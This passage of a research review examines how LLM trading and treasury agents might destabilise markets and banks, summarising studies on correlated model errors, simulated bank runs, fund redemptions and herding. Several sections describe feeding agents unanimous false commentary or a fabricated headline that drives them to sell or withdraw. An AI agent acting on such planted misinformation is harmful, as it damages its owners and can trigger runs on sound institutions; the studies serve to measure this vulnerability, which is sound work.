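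Even when models rank companies alike, the agents using them may not act at the same time. About a third of the variation in scores came from some models consistently scoring higher or lower than others. If two agents sell when a score falls below −0.3, and one agent's model always scores 0.2 higher than the other's, that agent sells later or not at all. Newer models disagreed less, though a substantial gap remained.

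### When more capable traders make the same trades

Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, tested whether more capable models also trade more alike, and what happens to prices if they do. They began by splitting each order into two parts. If a share trades at $100 and is worth $120, a sensible trader buys, and the part of the order that is proportional to the $20 gap pushes the price toward its proper value. The rest of the order reflects everything else, such as recent price trends or analysts' opinions. If these remainders are unrelated across traders, they cancel out in a large market. If they have an average correlation of ρ and a variance of σ², the variance of their average is

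(1 − ρ) × σ² ÷ N + ρ × σ²

The first term vanishes as the number of traders N grows, but the second does not.

The researchers gave seven models 64 trading scenarios with different price gaps, trends, volatility and analyst views, and averaged five answers per scenario. The variance of a single model's remainder was 0.021. Averaging across models could not remove 0.010 of this variance, which implies a correlation of nearly 0.5 between models. Averaging eight models would therefore reduce the variance to about 0.011, compared with 0.003 for eight independent traders.

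Pairs of more capable models were more correlated. Ross and colleagues measured capability with a general-knowledge exam and with users' votes in blind comparisons, neither of which tests trading. A regression on each pair's average capability and whether they shared a provider explained 58% of the variation in correlation across pairs using exam scores and 47% using votes. Capability was highly significant in both regressions (t = 4.88 and 3.94). Sharing a provider made no significant difference, so the researchers concluded that buying from more providers would not address the main cause of the correlation.

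That conclusion needs more evidence. The 21 pairs reuse the same seven models, so they contain less information than 21 separate observations, and the t-statistics are probably too high. The paper lists eight models, two from each of four companies, so any seven of them include only three pairs from the same company. Kim and colleagues had about 60,000 pairs on their larger leaderboard and did find that a shared company mattered. The remainder is also not necessarily a mistake, because if a price trend carries information, two good traders should respond to it in the same way. Weaker models may look less correlated simply because their answers are more erratic.

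To see the effect on prices, Ross and colleagues simulated 100 rounds of trading in a single asset. Its true value started at 100, jumped to 120 after a third of the rounds and fell to 90 after two thirds. The traders were LLM agents, which received a noisy estimate of the true value, and noise traders, which bought and sold at random. The LLM agents in each simulation were all copies of one model, either Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 or Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite.

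The price stayed closer to the true value as the number of LLM agents rose. When all the agents were LLMs, the average error was 1.33 for Gemini, 1.69 for Haiku and 2.10 for Sonnet. Sonnet, the most capable of the three, had the largest error because it placed the smallest orders for a given gap between price and value. So a market full of similar traders can price an asset well when their information is roughly right.

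This benefit depends on having a price that can adjust. When the price reaches the true value, the agents have no more reason to trade, so their agreement no longer moves the price. Bank withdrawals have no such stopping point, because deposits keep their full value until the bank stops paying.

### Shared misinformation as a trigger

Ross and colleagues then gave every agent eight pieces of commentary each round, all claiming that the estimate of the true value was 25% to 30% too high. When the true value rises to 120, an agent that follows the commentary estimates it at roughly 92 to 96. If the price is still 100, the agent sells when it should buy.

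With only LLM agents in the market, the average pricing error was five to seven times what it was with noise traders alone. Under neutral commentary, every order pushed the price in the right direction. Under the false commentary, 68% of Gemini's orders did, 54% of Haiku's and 42% of Sonnet's, which is worse than chance. Volatility rose with the share of LLM agents under both kinds of commentary, and for Haiku and Gemini it rose much more when the commentary was false.

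The test was severe. The agents received unanimous commentary in every round and had no way to check it. The commentary also told them to trade on the lower estimate, so some may have been following instructions more than believing a rumour. Each market contained copies of a single model, so the experiment doesn't show how much a mixture of models would have helped. Sonnet did worst, but three models are too few to establish that more capable models cause worse crashes.

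A simpler falsehood can affect individual decisions in much the same way. In *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?*, Wang and Saxena (2026) gave models from three developers a false, unsourced headline about an investigation into a company. The models sold in most or all cases, usually the entire position. When they saw only price movements, they behaved quite differently from one another. Using several providers may therefore protect a market against an ordinary fall in prices but do little against a frightening headline. For a bank, the headline might be a fabricated report of hidden losses, and an agent that withdrew at once would lose very little if the report were false.

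### Agents that encode the market alike

Comparing past decisions could miss a similarity that only matters in a crisis. Qiu and Han (2026), in *Representation Homogeneity and Systemic Instability in AI-Dominated Financial Markets*, propose a way to look for it inside the agents. Each agent in their model has two layers. The first turns market data, such as prices, order flow and volatility, into a set of features, and the second weights those features to forecast the next return:

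features = φ(W × market data)
forecast = θ × features

Here W and θ are tables of numbers that differ between agents, and φ is a fixed nonlinear function. Suppose two agents reduce the market to a trend and a volatility measure. One puts most weight on the trend and the other on volatility, so their forecasts usually differ. But if the warning sign in a crisis is something neither feature captures, such as buyers withdrawing, both agents will miss it.

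Qiu and Han measure this similarity by giving two agents the same set of market states and taking the root mean square of the distances between their features. They measure the distance between the agents' forecasts separately. Comparing the tables W directly would be misleading, because two different tables can produce nearly the same features. Since a sample of ordinary days contains few crises, they suggest adding extreme market states or giving them more weight.

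They expect agents with similar features to cause trouble in two stages. In calm periods, the agents forecast in the same direction and prices move smoothly, so measured volatility falls. Each agent sizes its position by dividing its forecast by the product of its risk aversion and the variance of returns. Ignoring trading costs and position limits, if daily volatility falls from 2% to 1%, the variance falls to a quarter and the position grows fourfold. When a shock brings volatility back to 2%, every agent's target position falls by three quarters, so they all sell at about the same time. The market maker who buys from them offers lower prices as unsold assets pile up, which pushes the market price down further.

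Qiu and Han plan to choose eight parameters so that the simulated market reproduces eight statistics of real high-frequency trading. The statistics include volatility, how strongly past returns predict later ones, and how far an order moves the price on normal days, in the most volatile 5% of periods and in the most volatile 1%. The parameters describe the market maker, the size of news shocks and how slowly positions adjust. Qiu and Han take the agents' risk aversion and learning speed from earlier literature rather than calibrating them.

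The main experiment makes the agents' features, risk aversion and learning speeds each either similar or varied, which gives eight combinations. Another makes the features more alike in 15 steps and looks for a point where crashes suddenly become more common. A third compares two groups of agents that have the same amount of disagreement within each group's forecasts, to within 5%, but only one group has similar features. If that group fares worse under stress, similar features would be a danger that can't be detected from forecasts alone.

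Qiu and Han expect instability to begin before the agents' features become identical. Their draft contains no calibrated values or simulation results, so this threshold is a hypothesis without a numerical estimate. The idea is plausible, but the theory is incomplete. They prove that similar features lower the maximum possible disagreement between forecasts, but whether agents converge under stress depends on φ and on the weights. Two agents with identical features and different weights can still disagree, and they may disagree more than usual if the features take extreme values in a crisis.

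### What separates agents that share a model

The best evidence on what copies of one model do with real market data comes from Fayaz, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Communication in Trading Agent Swarms*. They ran 200 LLM agents on simulated accounts of $100,000 for seven trading days in October 2026, using live prices. The agents used four models, and 40 of them, ten per model, had no contact with other agents. The ten on each model had the same instructions, tools, capital and schedule, so they were close to as similar as one would expect agents to be in practice.

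Two isolated agents on the same model had on average only 8% of their money in the same assets with Grok 4.6, 14% with DeepSeek V4 Pro and 18% with Opus 5.5. These figures exclude an S&P 500 index fund, which the instructions offered as a neutral holding. Agents on GPT-6.1 Sol ended up with almost everything in that fund, which the 8% to 18% range doesn't capture. Such pairs of isolated agents placed an order in the same stock and direction on 11% of mornings. But all fifty Opus agents, including the ten isolated ones, bought the chip maker TSMC, five of the isolated ones in the same second.

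Agents choosing among thousands of stocks can easily differ, but a treasury agent deciding whether to keep money in a bank has essentially two options. The experiment also took place in a week without a crisis. The low overlap in stocks is therefore not enough to show that agents can disagree about whether to withdraw money, although experiments on fund redemptions show that even identical LLM investors can.

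Giving copies of a model different instructions makes their answers somewhat less alike. When Begin and colleagues gave ten copies different roles, such as sceptic or domain expert, the correlation of their errors fell from 0.60 to 0.44, with no loss of accuracy. Making the answers more random also lowered the correlation, but a company is unlikely to want a treasury agent that decides at random. Schaeffer and colleagues likewise found that prompting made open-ended answers more varied.

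Differences between clients may affect AI advice less than companies assume. *One Size Fits None* (2026) compared the portfolios that LLMs recommended to different investors. GPT-4o tailored its advice most, while the newer GPT-5.4 models gave different clients more similar portfolios. When the GPT-5.4 models could search the web, they spread each portfolio over more assets but steered clients toward the same set of current products. Web search is therefore a common influence that a company might not notice, because it looks like a source of fresh information.

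Customers of one vendor share its default settings, which can differ from another vendor's. In *Investor risk profiles of large language models* (2026), GPT, Gemini and Llama models each answered an investor questionnaire 100 times. They reported similar investment horizons but different risk tolerances. A company that does not specify a risk tolerance may end up with the same default as the vendor's other customers who did not specify one.

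*The Self Driving Portfolio* (2026), which describes an investment system with 21 portfolio-building agents, warns that running them all on one LLM could turn apparent diversification into a single hidden bet. It recommends using several models and adding conventional optimisation software whose calculations don't depend on an LLM. Both points rest on reasoning about the system's design, not on measurements. Such software makes agents' decisions less alike if their owners set different limits, but a shared minimum credit rating would make them more alike again.

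Private data and cash needs are the least studied. None of these experiments gave agents different payrolls, loan conditions or conversations with a banker and then measured how much their decisions diverged. Ross and colleagues do report that similar finances made agents act alike. Their simulated traders began with the same portfolio, so they ran out of cash or shares at similar times and then behaved similarly, regardless of the model. Real companies start with different balances and owe money on different days, which should spread out their ordinary transfers. These differences may matter less in a scare, because a company that doesn't need its cash until next month still has a reason to move it today.

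## Experiments with AI depositors, fund investors and lenders

Researchers have begun to test AI agents as depositors, fund investors and lenders in games where withdrawing is safe and staying pays more only if enough others stay. Agents that learn by trial and error can withdraw far too often, and copies of the same language model disagree about whether to withdraw. This disagreement does limited harm when everyone decides once, but it can bring down a sound bank when they decide again every round.

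### Thirty investors and one fund

Anand and colleagues built their game around a mutual fund with 50 investors, who hold one share each. Twenty of them never leave. The other 30 choose between redeeming now for a payment of 1 and staying. To pay out 1, the fund has to sell assets worth 1.25, so every redemption costs the investors who remain. If W investors redeem, each one who stays receives

(50 − 1.25 × W) ÷ (50 − W) × 2 × θ

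where θ is a number from 0 to 1 that measures how well the fund's investments are doing. At θ = 0.6, staying pays 1.125 if ten others redeem and 0.90 if 25 do, and it stops being worthwhile once more than 20 redeem. Below θ = 0.5, redeeming is better whatever the others do, and above about 0.77, staying is. In between, there are two equilibria, as in Diamond and Dybvig's bank: all 30 stay or all 30 redeem.

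The researchers ran the game with Q-learning agents and separately with LLM agents. They also had one agent of each kind play alone. Both correctly switched from redeeming to staying at about θ = 0.5, so the mistakes described below don't come from an inability to value the fund.

The Q-learning agents started with no knowledge of the payoffs. They played 500,000 rounds, choosing at random at first and experimenting less over time. By the end, all 30 redeemed when θ was below about 0.56 and stayed when it was above. They learned this rule without communicating, and it is the best one for an investor who expects each of the others to be equally likely to redeem or stay. The result is fairly good for the fund, because needless runs happen only when θ is between 0.50 and 0.56.

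### Learning from losses

Anand and colleagues then made θ the probability that the fund's investments pay 2 rather than nothing. The average payoff stayed the same, so an investor who cares only about averages should behave as before. But the Q-learning agents began redeeming even at values of θ where staying was better whatever anyone else did. Economists call this avoidance after bad outcomes the hot stove effect, named for Mark Twain's cat, which sat on a hot stove lid and then avoided cold ones too.

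The Q-learning update rule shows how this happens. Suppose θ is 0.8 and everyone is staying, so staying pays 2 four times out of five, an average of 1.6. An agent that has learned this correctly scores staying at 1.6 and redeeming at 1.0. At the experiment's learning rate of 0.1, each default cuts the score for staying by 10%.

| Defaults in a row | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
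| Score for staying | 1.60 | 1.44 | 1.30 | 1.17 | 1.05 | 0.94 |

After five defaults in a row, redeeming looks better to the agent. Such a streak happens only about once in 3,000 tries, but the agent plays half a million rounds, enough to encounter one. From then on it redeems except when it experiments, which happens in fewer than 1% of rounds by the end of training.

An agent may keep redeeming even after it tries staying in the fund and gets lucky. If the other 29 agents are also redeeming, a successful stay pays only 1.31, which raises its score for staying from 0.94 to 0.98. The agent then goes back to redeeming, although staying would pay it 1.05 on average if everyone else left and 1.6 if everyone else stayed.

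The agents' behavior depended heavily on the size of the rare loss. When investors could recover 0.75 after a default, with the average payoff unchanged, agents switched to staying at a θ about 0.2 lower and stopped redeeming where staying was clearly better. At θ = 0.8, the agents first learned to stay but later drifted back toward redeeming. A lower learning rate delayed this drift but did not prevent it. In a version where all investors could leave and the fund could run out of money, agents kept redeeming until θ reached about 0.95, compared with about 0.85 in the earlier version.

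This bias is a danger for one kind of training, but it is fairly easy to avoid. The agents updated only the score of the action they had taken. A treasury agent that has withdrawn its company's cash from a bank can still see whether the bank survived, and using that result to update the score for staying would remove most of the bias. A company is also unlikely to let an agent learn by losing real deposits. An agent could still learn the bias in a simulator that produces too many total losses and allows too little experimenting, and every customer who bought that agent would then get the same bias.

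### Copies of one model that disagree

Anand and colleagues used DeepSeek R1-0528, a 2025 reasoning model, for the LLM agents. All 30 investors got the same prompt, with the payoff formula and the value of θ, and each decided once in a separate call with the randomness setting at zero. They all redeemed when θ was below 0.5 and all stayed when it was above 0.77. Between those values, some redeemed and some stayed.

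The agents made few arithmetic errors but differed over what the other 29 would do. The researchers extracted from each agent's reasoning text how many redemptions by others would make staying a mistake. In the version with defaults, the agents gave the correct figure of 20 at θ = 0.6, and nearly all their estimates at other values were also correct. At θ = 0.55, agents stayed if they expected everyone to settle on the better outcome. They redeemed if they expected everyone to play safe, gave each of the others an even chance of leaving, or looked only at the worst case. The prompt gave no reason to prefer one of these views, so tiny numerical differences between calls were enough to make identical copies choose differently.

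Using the same model therefore doesn't guarantee the same decision, at least on a question with two defensible answers. But this offers limited protection against a run, because the copies disagreed only in the middle range and made the same decision outside it. A false report that made the fund look worse than 0.5 would presumably have led all 30 to withdraw, even though each had reasoned correctly from the number it was given.

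The possibility of default barely changed what the LLM agents did, because they compared average payoffs and ignored how much payoffs varied. That makes them steadier than the Q-learning agents. But this approach is poorly suited to a payroll account, since a good average doesn't help a company that can't pay its staff this month, so a treasurer might well instruct the agent to be more cautious.

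The agents reasoned more alike when each received slightly different information. Each saw only a private reading of θ, which could be off by up to 0.05, and the prompt explained how the readings arose. All 30 assumed that the others would redeem if their readings fell below some cutoff, and tried to work out what it was. The global-games formula puts it at about 0.57. In the round where θ was 0.55, 16 agents redeemed and 14 stayed because their readings differed. That was somewhat fewer redemptions than the 21 or 22 the formula predicts on average. When readings could be off by only 0.01, redemptions fell abruptly from nearly all agents to nearly none as θ rose around the cutoff, as the theory predicts.

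The Q-learning agents performed worse with the noisier readings. Agents with pessimistic readings redeemed, which lowered the payoff for those who stayed, and some of those agents learned to redeem as well. Redemptions therefore exceeded the theoretical level, though some agents continued to stay.

It is unclear how far the LLM agents would agree in a real scare. The prompt described a hidden value observed with small, evenly spread errors, which is the standard textbook set-up for a global game, and some of the agents identified it as one in their reasoning texts. A treasury agent reading a worrying headline is not told how everyone else's information was generated. Anand and colleagues expect more disagreement when the prompt leaves that out, but they did not test this.

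The researchers also tested different wordings of the simpler game. Replacing the formulas with everyday language made no significant difference, but fewer agents redeemed when all mention of funds and investors was removed. The researchers suspect that training on human preferences has made models more cautious about money, so that financial language alone prompts some of them to redeem.

### When depositors decide again every round

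*Financial Fragility in Societies of LLM Agents* describes FRAIL, a test framework in which withdrawals change the situation for the remaining agents. Its bank has 15 depositors with about 1 each, cash of 1.125, and 15.075 units of long-term assets. Each unit of assets pays 1.131 if held to the end and 0.85 if sold early. A depositor who withdraws gets 1, while one who stays to the end gets 1.114 if the bank survives. The bank fails if it can't pay a withdrawal, or if its cash and the final value of its remaining assets no longer cover what it owes. Under these rules, it can lose up to 8.48 of its 15 in deposits without failing.

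A depositor who has still not withdrawn just after that point recovers about 0.84. Staying therefore risks losing 0.16 to gain 0.114, which is worthwhile if the chance of failure is below about 41%.

The game lasts up to 12 rounds, but the depositors don't know how many there are. In each round, they see the bank's balance sheet from the end of the previous round and the share of deposits that has just been withdrawn. They can't talk to each other, and anyone who withdraws can't return. Each depositor gives a probability of withdrawing, from 0 to 100 percent, and the software uses it to decide at random whether they withdraw.

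The researchers ran five episodes with each of seven models, and the bank failed in 27 of the 35 (77%). Results varied widely by model. The bank failed in all five episodes with GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.6 Terra, Claude Sonnet 5 and GLM-5.3 Flash, in four with Qwen3.8 Flash, in three with MiniMax-M3 and in none with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. Five episodes per model is a small sample, so even with a model whose bank failed every time, the bank might survive in up to about four in ten episodes of a longer test.

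A second game in FRAIL replaces the depositors with lenders whose loans come due at different times. A borrower owes 1 to each of eight lenders. It has 0.2 in cash, plus assets that will pay 9.5 between rounds 4 and 7 but fetch only 70% of that if it sells them early. Two loans come due in each of rounds 1, 3, 5 and 7, and a lender whose loan is due can demand repayment or extend the loan by a round at 2% interest. The borrower defaulted in 29 of 35 episodes (83%), and 26 of these defaults came before its first assets matured in round 4.

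Any two demands for repayment before round 4 are enough to make the borrower default. If both lenders due in round 1 demand repayment, for example, the borrower owes them 2.04 and has to sell 2.63 of assets to raise the cash it lacks. That leaves 6.87 to cover the 6.89 it will owe the other six lenders at the end, so it defaults. The same calculation for rounds 2 and 3 gives the same result.

DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, which had saved every bank, lost all five borrowers, while Claude Sonnet 5, which had lost every bank, saved three borrowers. A model's good record in one kind of run is evidently a poor guide to how it will behave in another, which makes it difficult to certify a model as safe in general. In the framework's crowdfunding game, where hesitating does no damage, 77% of the projects launched.

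### How much of the 77% comes from the set-up

The researchers deliberately chose numbers for the experiment that let coordinated agents succeed comfortably and make failure likely for uncoordinated ones, so the 77% is not an estimate of how often AI depositors would cause a real bank to fail. A bank with more capital or more cash would survive withdrawals that make this one fail.

They also tested four of the models, not including DeepSeek, in an easier setting where the bank had more cash and its assets paid 1.18. By the same arithmetic, the bank could now lose about 11.5 of its 15 in deposits and survive. It still failed in 17 of 20 episodes. So for these four models, the failures don't depend on the bank starting out close to failure.

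The use of probabilities is a more serious concern. An agent that gives a 5% chance of withdrawing probably means that it intends to stay. But if every depositor gives 5% in every round, the share that has left after 12 rounds is

1 − 0.95¹² = 46%

and the bank fails in about one episode in five without anyone ever becoming alarmed. If they all give 8.5%, it fails about 77% of the time. Mild caution, repeated often enough, could in principle produce the whole headline result.

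The probabilities the agents reported show that polite hedging about uncertainty isn't the whole explanation. Without any commitment mechanism, the average rose toward 53% as the game went on. That average somewhat overstates the agents' alarm, because the researchers carry a failed bank's last reading forward through the remaining rounds. In the easier setting, however, a constant probability would have to be about 15% per round to cause as many failures, which is too high to be only polite hedging.

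Random draws may still have started many of these runs. If all 15 depositors give a 10% chance of withdrawing in the first round, at least one of them leaves in about four episodes out of five. Asked a yes-or-no question instead, all 15 might have answered "stay". Depositors see any withdrawals in the next prompt, and every prompt reminds them that heavy redemptions may indicate elevated risk. The researchers list direct decisions as a possible robustness test but didn't run it, so it isn't clear how many of the 27 banks would have failed without the random first withdrawals.

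Every depositor in an episode also ran on the same model, so the experiment covers the extreme case of model homogeneity. If depositors ran on different models, a few DeepSeek depositors might make a run less likely, or they might withdraw too once others did. The depositors also had no bills to pay and needed no human approval. Bills would add withdrawals unrelated to the risk of a run, while human approval would slow withdrawals down.

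### Promises to stay

FRAIL also tests three ways for agents to commit to staying. The software enforces all three, so an agent that commits can't withdraw until the commitment expires or the agent completes the exit procedure.

With compensated commitments, the bank or borrower offers agents a payment for staying. An agent that accepts can't back out early, and it gets the payment only if the bank or borrower survives. With centralised agreements, the bank or borrower asks agents to commit without paying them. Agents that sign can leave after giving one round's notice, and the bank or borrower can publish a certified total of what others have committed. With coalitions, depositors or lenders organise themselves. Members can see who has joined and how much money they have committed, and they can vote to announce the total to outsiders. In the bank game, leaving a coalition takes three rounds,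 and members who leave can't rejoin.

| Mechanism | Failed banks out of 35 | Failed borrowers out of 35 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 27 | 29 |
| Compensated commitments | 16 | 17 |
| Centralised agreements | 10 | 13 |
| Coalitions | 9 | 15 |

Coalitions cut bank failures from 77% to 26%. Part of this drop is mechanical, because the bank fails only when depositors withdraw more than 8.48. Once coalition members have locked in 6.52, the bank survives even if everyone else runs. Members locked in an average of 6.35 in the first round alone. Coalitions also seem to have calmed the depositors outside them, whose average probability of withdrawing stayed near 20%. When no commitments were possible, the average rose toward 53%.

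Paying for promises worked least well, securing average commitments of 8.9, compared with 10.2 for unpaid agreements and 11.9 for coalitions. A promised payment counts as a debt immediately, which weakens the bank that offers it, so banks used the offers sparingly. The experiment can't isolate the effect of communication because the mechanisms differ in several ways at once, including how members can leave and how quickly they get new information. It therefore doesn't establish the researchers' conclusion that communication matters more than money.

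The averages again hide a split between models. With coalitions available, five models saved all 25 of their banks, while the two GPT-5.6 models saved one of their ten. A voluntary scheme doesn't help much if a widely used model tends not to join it or joins too late.

Outside a simulation, somebody would have to enforce the promises. A company could sign a contract with its bank that locks up part of its balance, but its treasurer would have to accept that the money might be unavailable when payroll is due. Companies with spare cash could do this more easily than companies that need their deposits every week. The exit procedure could also lead to a slower kind of run, because members of a FRAIL coalition can see who has asked to leave and can add their own names over the three rounds.

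### Why one decision looks safer than twelve

The results of the fund game and FRAIL are easier to reconcile than they seem. LLM agents in the fund game appear to analyze carefully but reach different conclusions, while most of those in FRAIL appear to panic together.

For some values of θ, the rewards for staying are similar in the two games. A FRAIL depositor who stays gets 1.114 if things go well, and a fund investor who stays gets the same when nobody redeems and θ is about 0.56. That value is in the range where copies of DeepSeek R1 split between staying and redeeming. The fund game ends after that split. The fund pays those who leave, 20 investors always remain, and the rules prevent the fund from running out of money. In FRAIL, the depositors who stayed after the first round would see that others had left and that the bank had sold assets at a loss, and they would have to decide again.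 If a fifth of the remaining depositors leave in each round, the bank fails in the fourth.

When decisions are repeated, a depositor who leaves also can't come back, while one who stays has 11 more chances to leave. Disagreement among copies limits redemptions when everyone decides once, but in a repeated game it therefore keeps producing early withdrawals.

The agents also had different information. The fund investors in the basic game knew θ exactly and had a formula for every outcome. FRAIL's depositors had the rules and a balance sheet from the previous round, and had to judge how much a withdrawal meant. In their prompts, Anand and colleagues told each agent to maximise its return and asked for a decision. FRAIL's bank prompt describes the model as "simulating the behavior of a single depositor" and includes a request for a probability and a reminder about heavy redemptions. The fund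 game used one older model with randomness set to zero, while FRAIL used seven newer models at a higher setting.

Repetition is probably the most important of these differences, because it turns a moderate share of leavers into a run even if no agent reasons badly. Confirming this would require running the same models through both games and changing one feature at a time. The repeated game is closer to what treasury agents face, since software that checks balances every hour can reconsider a decision to stay many times a day.

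### Simulated people and AI agents

Some researchers ask language models to play depositors to learn about people. *Social Contagion and Bank Runs* describes a simulation based on the bank runs of March 2023, with banks standing in for Silicon Valley Bank, First Republic and a safer regional bank. Each bank has 50 depositors, who see its condition, the last round's withdrawals and posts from their neighbours on a social network. The researchers used Twitter data to set how concentrated the network was and how strongly worry about one bank spread to another. The language model GPT-4.1 mini decides whether each depositor withdraws, and can write a post for that depositor's neighbours.

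In the main run with LLM depositors, 81.3% of uninsured and 34.5% of insured depositors withdrew. These figures come from a single run and are hard to reconcile with its other results. Silicon Valley Bank lost only 30% of its deposits before it failed. About 93% of its depositors were uninsured, so if 81.3% of those had got their money out, the bank would have lost more than three quarters of its deposits. The paper doesn't explain the discrepancy. The 81.3% may include attempted withdrawals that never went through, because the software processes withdrawals of at most 10% of deposits per round and closes this bank once 25% has gone.

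Uninsured depositors withdraw more than insured ones, as expected, but the prompt accounts for much of this gap. It includes a warning to uninsured depositors that they will probably lose most or all of their money if the bank fails, and a list of things that make a depositor more likely to withdraw, such as a rising risk of default, worried neighbours and many withdrawals in the last round. These instructions are enough to produce a gap even in a model with no understanding of runs.

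The paper's findings about how trouble spreads between banks are more useful here. Across 20 runs for each setting, First Republic failed 20% of the time when its only link to Silicon Valley Bank was a small group of shared depositors. It failed 65% of the time when depositors within each bank could also influence one another through the network, and 85% when general worry spread between the banks as well. The overall pattern was the same when a simple formula replaced the language model, so the structure of the network seems to matter more than what makes the decisions. A treasury agent that spreads a company's cash over several banks creates this kind of shared depositor. The agent would be watching all the banks, so it could carry doubts from one to another without a social network.

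*Bank Run, Interrupted*, by Sophia Kazinnik, who also worked on the fund-redemption study, explicitly uses a language model to study how people behave. She had the model play people of various ages, incomes and other characteristics, showed these simulated people a viral post about a bank run, and tested which messages from a bank would stop them withdrawing. According to the *Online Appendix for "Bank Run, Interrupted"*, she compared their answers with those of 1,200 Americans surveyed in March 2025. The respondents imagined that some of their deposits were uninsured and that a popular account was urging everyone to withdraw their cash. Depending on their group, they then read, for example, an email from their bank, a text from someone they knew there, or a headline quoting the chair of the Federal Reserve.

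A model that stands in for human depositors should answer as people do, including when they are frightened or misinformed. One synthetic depositor explained that it was close to retirement and couldn't take the risk. That is a sensible imitation of an older saver, but it doesn't show what the same model would do with a company's $50 million, an investment policy and a live data feed. The better a model imitates people, the less its answers in such a test reveal about how it would behave as a treasury agent. FRAIL, by contrast, is meant to study AI agents, but its bank prompt asks for a simulated depositor, so some of the alarm it recorded may be imitation of a worried saver.

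The difference matters for a bank trying to stop a run. Kazinnik found that direct, personal messages with strong reassurances made her synthetic depositors much less willing to withdraw. Treasury agents may respond better to figures they can check. In FRAIL, one Claude Sonnet 5 depositor put its chance of withdrawing at only 5%, citing the absence of any withdrawals and a certified total of deposits that others had promised to leave in place. Nobody has yet tested the two kinds of message on the same agents.

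## Experiments with AI traders

Economists have long used laboratory markets to test whether people herd, following the crowd against their own information. Researchers have now run some of the same experiments on LLM agents, and the agents herded very little.

### How the herding experiment works

Hansen and Lee (2026), in *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, gave LLMs a trading game that Cipriani and Guarino ran with 32 finance professionals in London for a study published in 2009. The asset in the game is equally likely to be worth 0 or 100, and traders don't learn which until the end. They get private signals that are correct 70% of the time. A white signal suggests that the asset is worth 100, and a blue one suggests that it is worth 0.

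The traders play in groups of eight. In each of eight rounds, a computer picks one trader, who can buy or sell one unit at a price quoted by an automated market maker, or do nothing. The others see the trade but not the signal it was based on.

To identify herding, the experiment asks every trader to state, before the computer picks, what they would do with a white signal and with a blue one. A trader who would buy on white and sell on blue is using the signal, while one who would buy on either is ignoring it. Buying on either signal counts as herding if most earlier trades were purchases.

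Whether herding is profitable depends on how fast the price moves. The market maker sets the price at the asset's expected value, given the trades so far. In one version of the game, it knows that every trader has a signal, so prices move fast. One purchase raises the price from 50 to 70, and a second raises it to 84. A trader who then gets a blue signal does best to sell at 84, because the blue signal cancels one of the two white signals that the purchases implied, which makes the asset worth 70 on average. By the same reasoning, traders do best to follow their own signals at any price.

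In the other version, the market maker sees only a 15% chance that there is any news, so it treats most trades as noise and prices move slowly. Two purchases raise the price only to 58. But a trader with a signal knows that there is news and that the two buyers probably had signals too. Under the game's formulas, even a trader with a blue signal should expect the asset to be worth about 69, so buying is profitable on average with either signal.

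### People and LLMs compared

Hansen and Lee used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Llama 3 70B and Nova Pro. Each model played the game separately, and the LLM figures below are averages across the four models.

| Decision | People, fast prices | LLMs, fast prices | People, slow prices | LLMs, slow prices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follows either signal | 45.7% | 61.0% | 50.9% | 97.4% |
| Follows one signal, doesn't trade on the other | 19.6% | 29.5% | 20.1% | 2.6% |
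| Makes the same trade on either signal | 19.0% | 9.4% | 12.0% | 0% |
| – with the crowd (herding) | 4.9% | 0% | 6.2% | 0% |
| – against the crowd | 8.9% | 9.4% | 2.4% | 0% |
| Doesn't trade on either signal | 12.3% | 0.1% | 16.5% | 0% |
| Trades opposite to both signals | 3.4% | 0% | 0.5% | 0% |

The split between herding and trading against the crowd is an estimate for people, because Cipriani and Guarino didn't publish enough detail to calculate it exactly. (The two rows don't add up to the one above them because some of these trades came when earlier purchases and sales were level.)

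The LLMs never herded, but the professionals herded in only about 5% or 6% of their decisions, so there wasn't much herding for AI to remove. People and the models differed more in how often they refused to trade.

Hansen and Lee call a decision rational if it follows the signal, which is slightly misleading in the slow-price game. Herding would have been more profitable in 37% of the LLMs' decisions there, but the models never herded in those cases. In one session, a run of mostly purchases had taken the price to 62. Claude 3.7 valued the asset at 70 with a white signal and at 30 with a blue one, which is right only if the earlier trades carry no information. Given those trades, the correct values were 96 and 83. With a blue signal, the model was therefore prepared to sell an asset worth 83 for 62.

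The same oversight can make an agent buy in a falling market. In a fast-price session, a run of sales had pushed the price down to about 16, and one agent was willing to buy even on a blue signal because it mistakenly put the value at 30. Markets do benefit from such buyers in a sell-off.

### Prompting the models to herd

Hansen and Lee then changed the prompt. Whenever theory made herding the best choice, they added a line stating that it was optimal to follow the herd regardless of the signal. In the slow-price game, herding rose from zero to 47% of decisions, and the average expected profit per decision rose from 3.8 to 15 lire, the game's currency. Claude 3.5 and Llama 3 herded in 75% of their decisions, while Nova Pro never herded.

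The herding prompt comes close to giving the models the answer, so it doesn't show that an instruction to maximise profit is enough to make LLMs herd. When Hansen and Lee gave the models a profile that told them to maximise their payoff using all available information, little changed. No firm could write the herding prompt for a real market, because nobody knows in advance when the crowd is right. But the extra profit gives firms a reason to train agents that can work out when to follow the crowd.

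Such agents would change how markets fail. Hansen and Lee simulated 100 rounds of the slow-price game with traders who behaved like the prompted models. In three quarters of the runs, the final price was within 0.13 of the true value. In the worst run, it was off by 99.99 because an early wrong signal led traders to follow one another to the opposite extreme. Prices typically reached the right value faster than with the unprompted models, but a few runs failed completely, which did not happen with the unprompted models.

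### The same signal for everyone

Every trader in this game has a private signal, and traders who follow their signals make different trades because the signals differ. The game doesn't test what happens when everybody reads the same headline, but the results in the table strongly suggest that if 100 LLM traders in the slow-price game shared one blue signal, at least 97 would sell, compared with between 51 and 83 of 100 professionals. A blue signal is wrong 30% of the time, and then almost all the LLM traders would be selling an asset worth 100. With fast prices, the contrast between LLMs and professionals is less clear, since the range for LLMs runs from 61 to nearly 100.

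The averages over four LLMs can also hide this kind of agreement. In another variation, Hansen and Lee used red for good news and green for bad, and about a quarter of all decisions were then exactly backwards. Claude 3.7 behaved much as before and Nova Pro mostly traded correctly, but Claude 3.5 got every decision wrong, so a market made up of Claude 3.5 traders would have sold on every piece of good news.

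All four models are now old, and nobody appears to have repeated the full experiment with current ones. There is some evidence that herding varies by model. In *Behavioral Consistency Validation for LLM Agents* (2026), agents could switch between two trading styles and saw how many others were using each. Agents running on Qwen, a Chinese model family, tended to join the majority sooner and on weaker evidence that its style was working. Agents running on other models gave more weight to how well a style performed than to how many agents used it.

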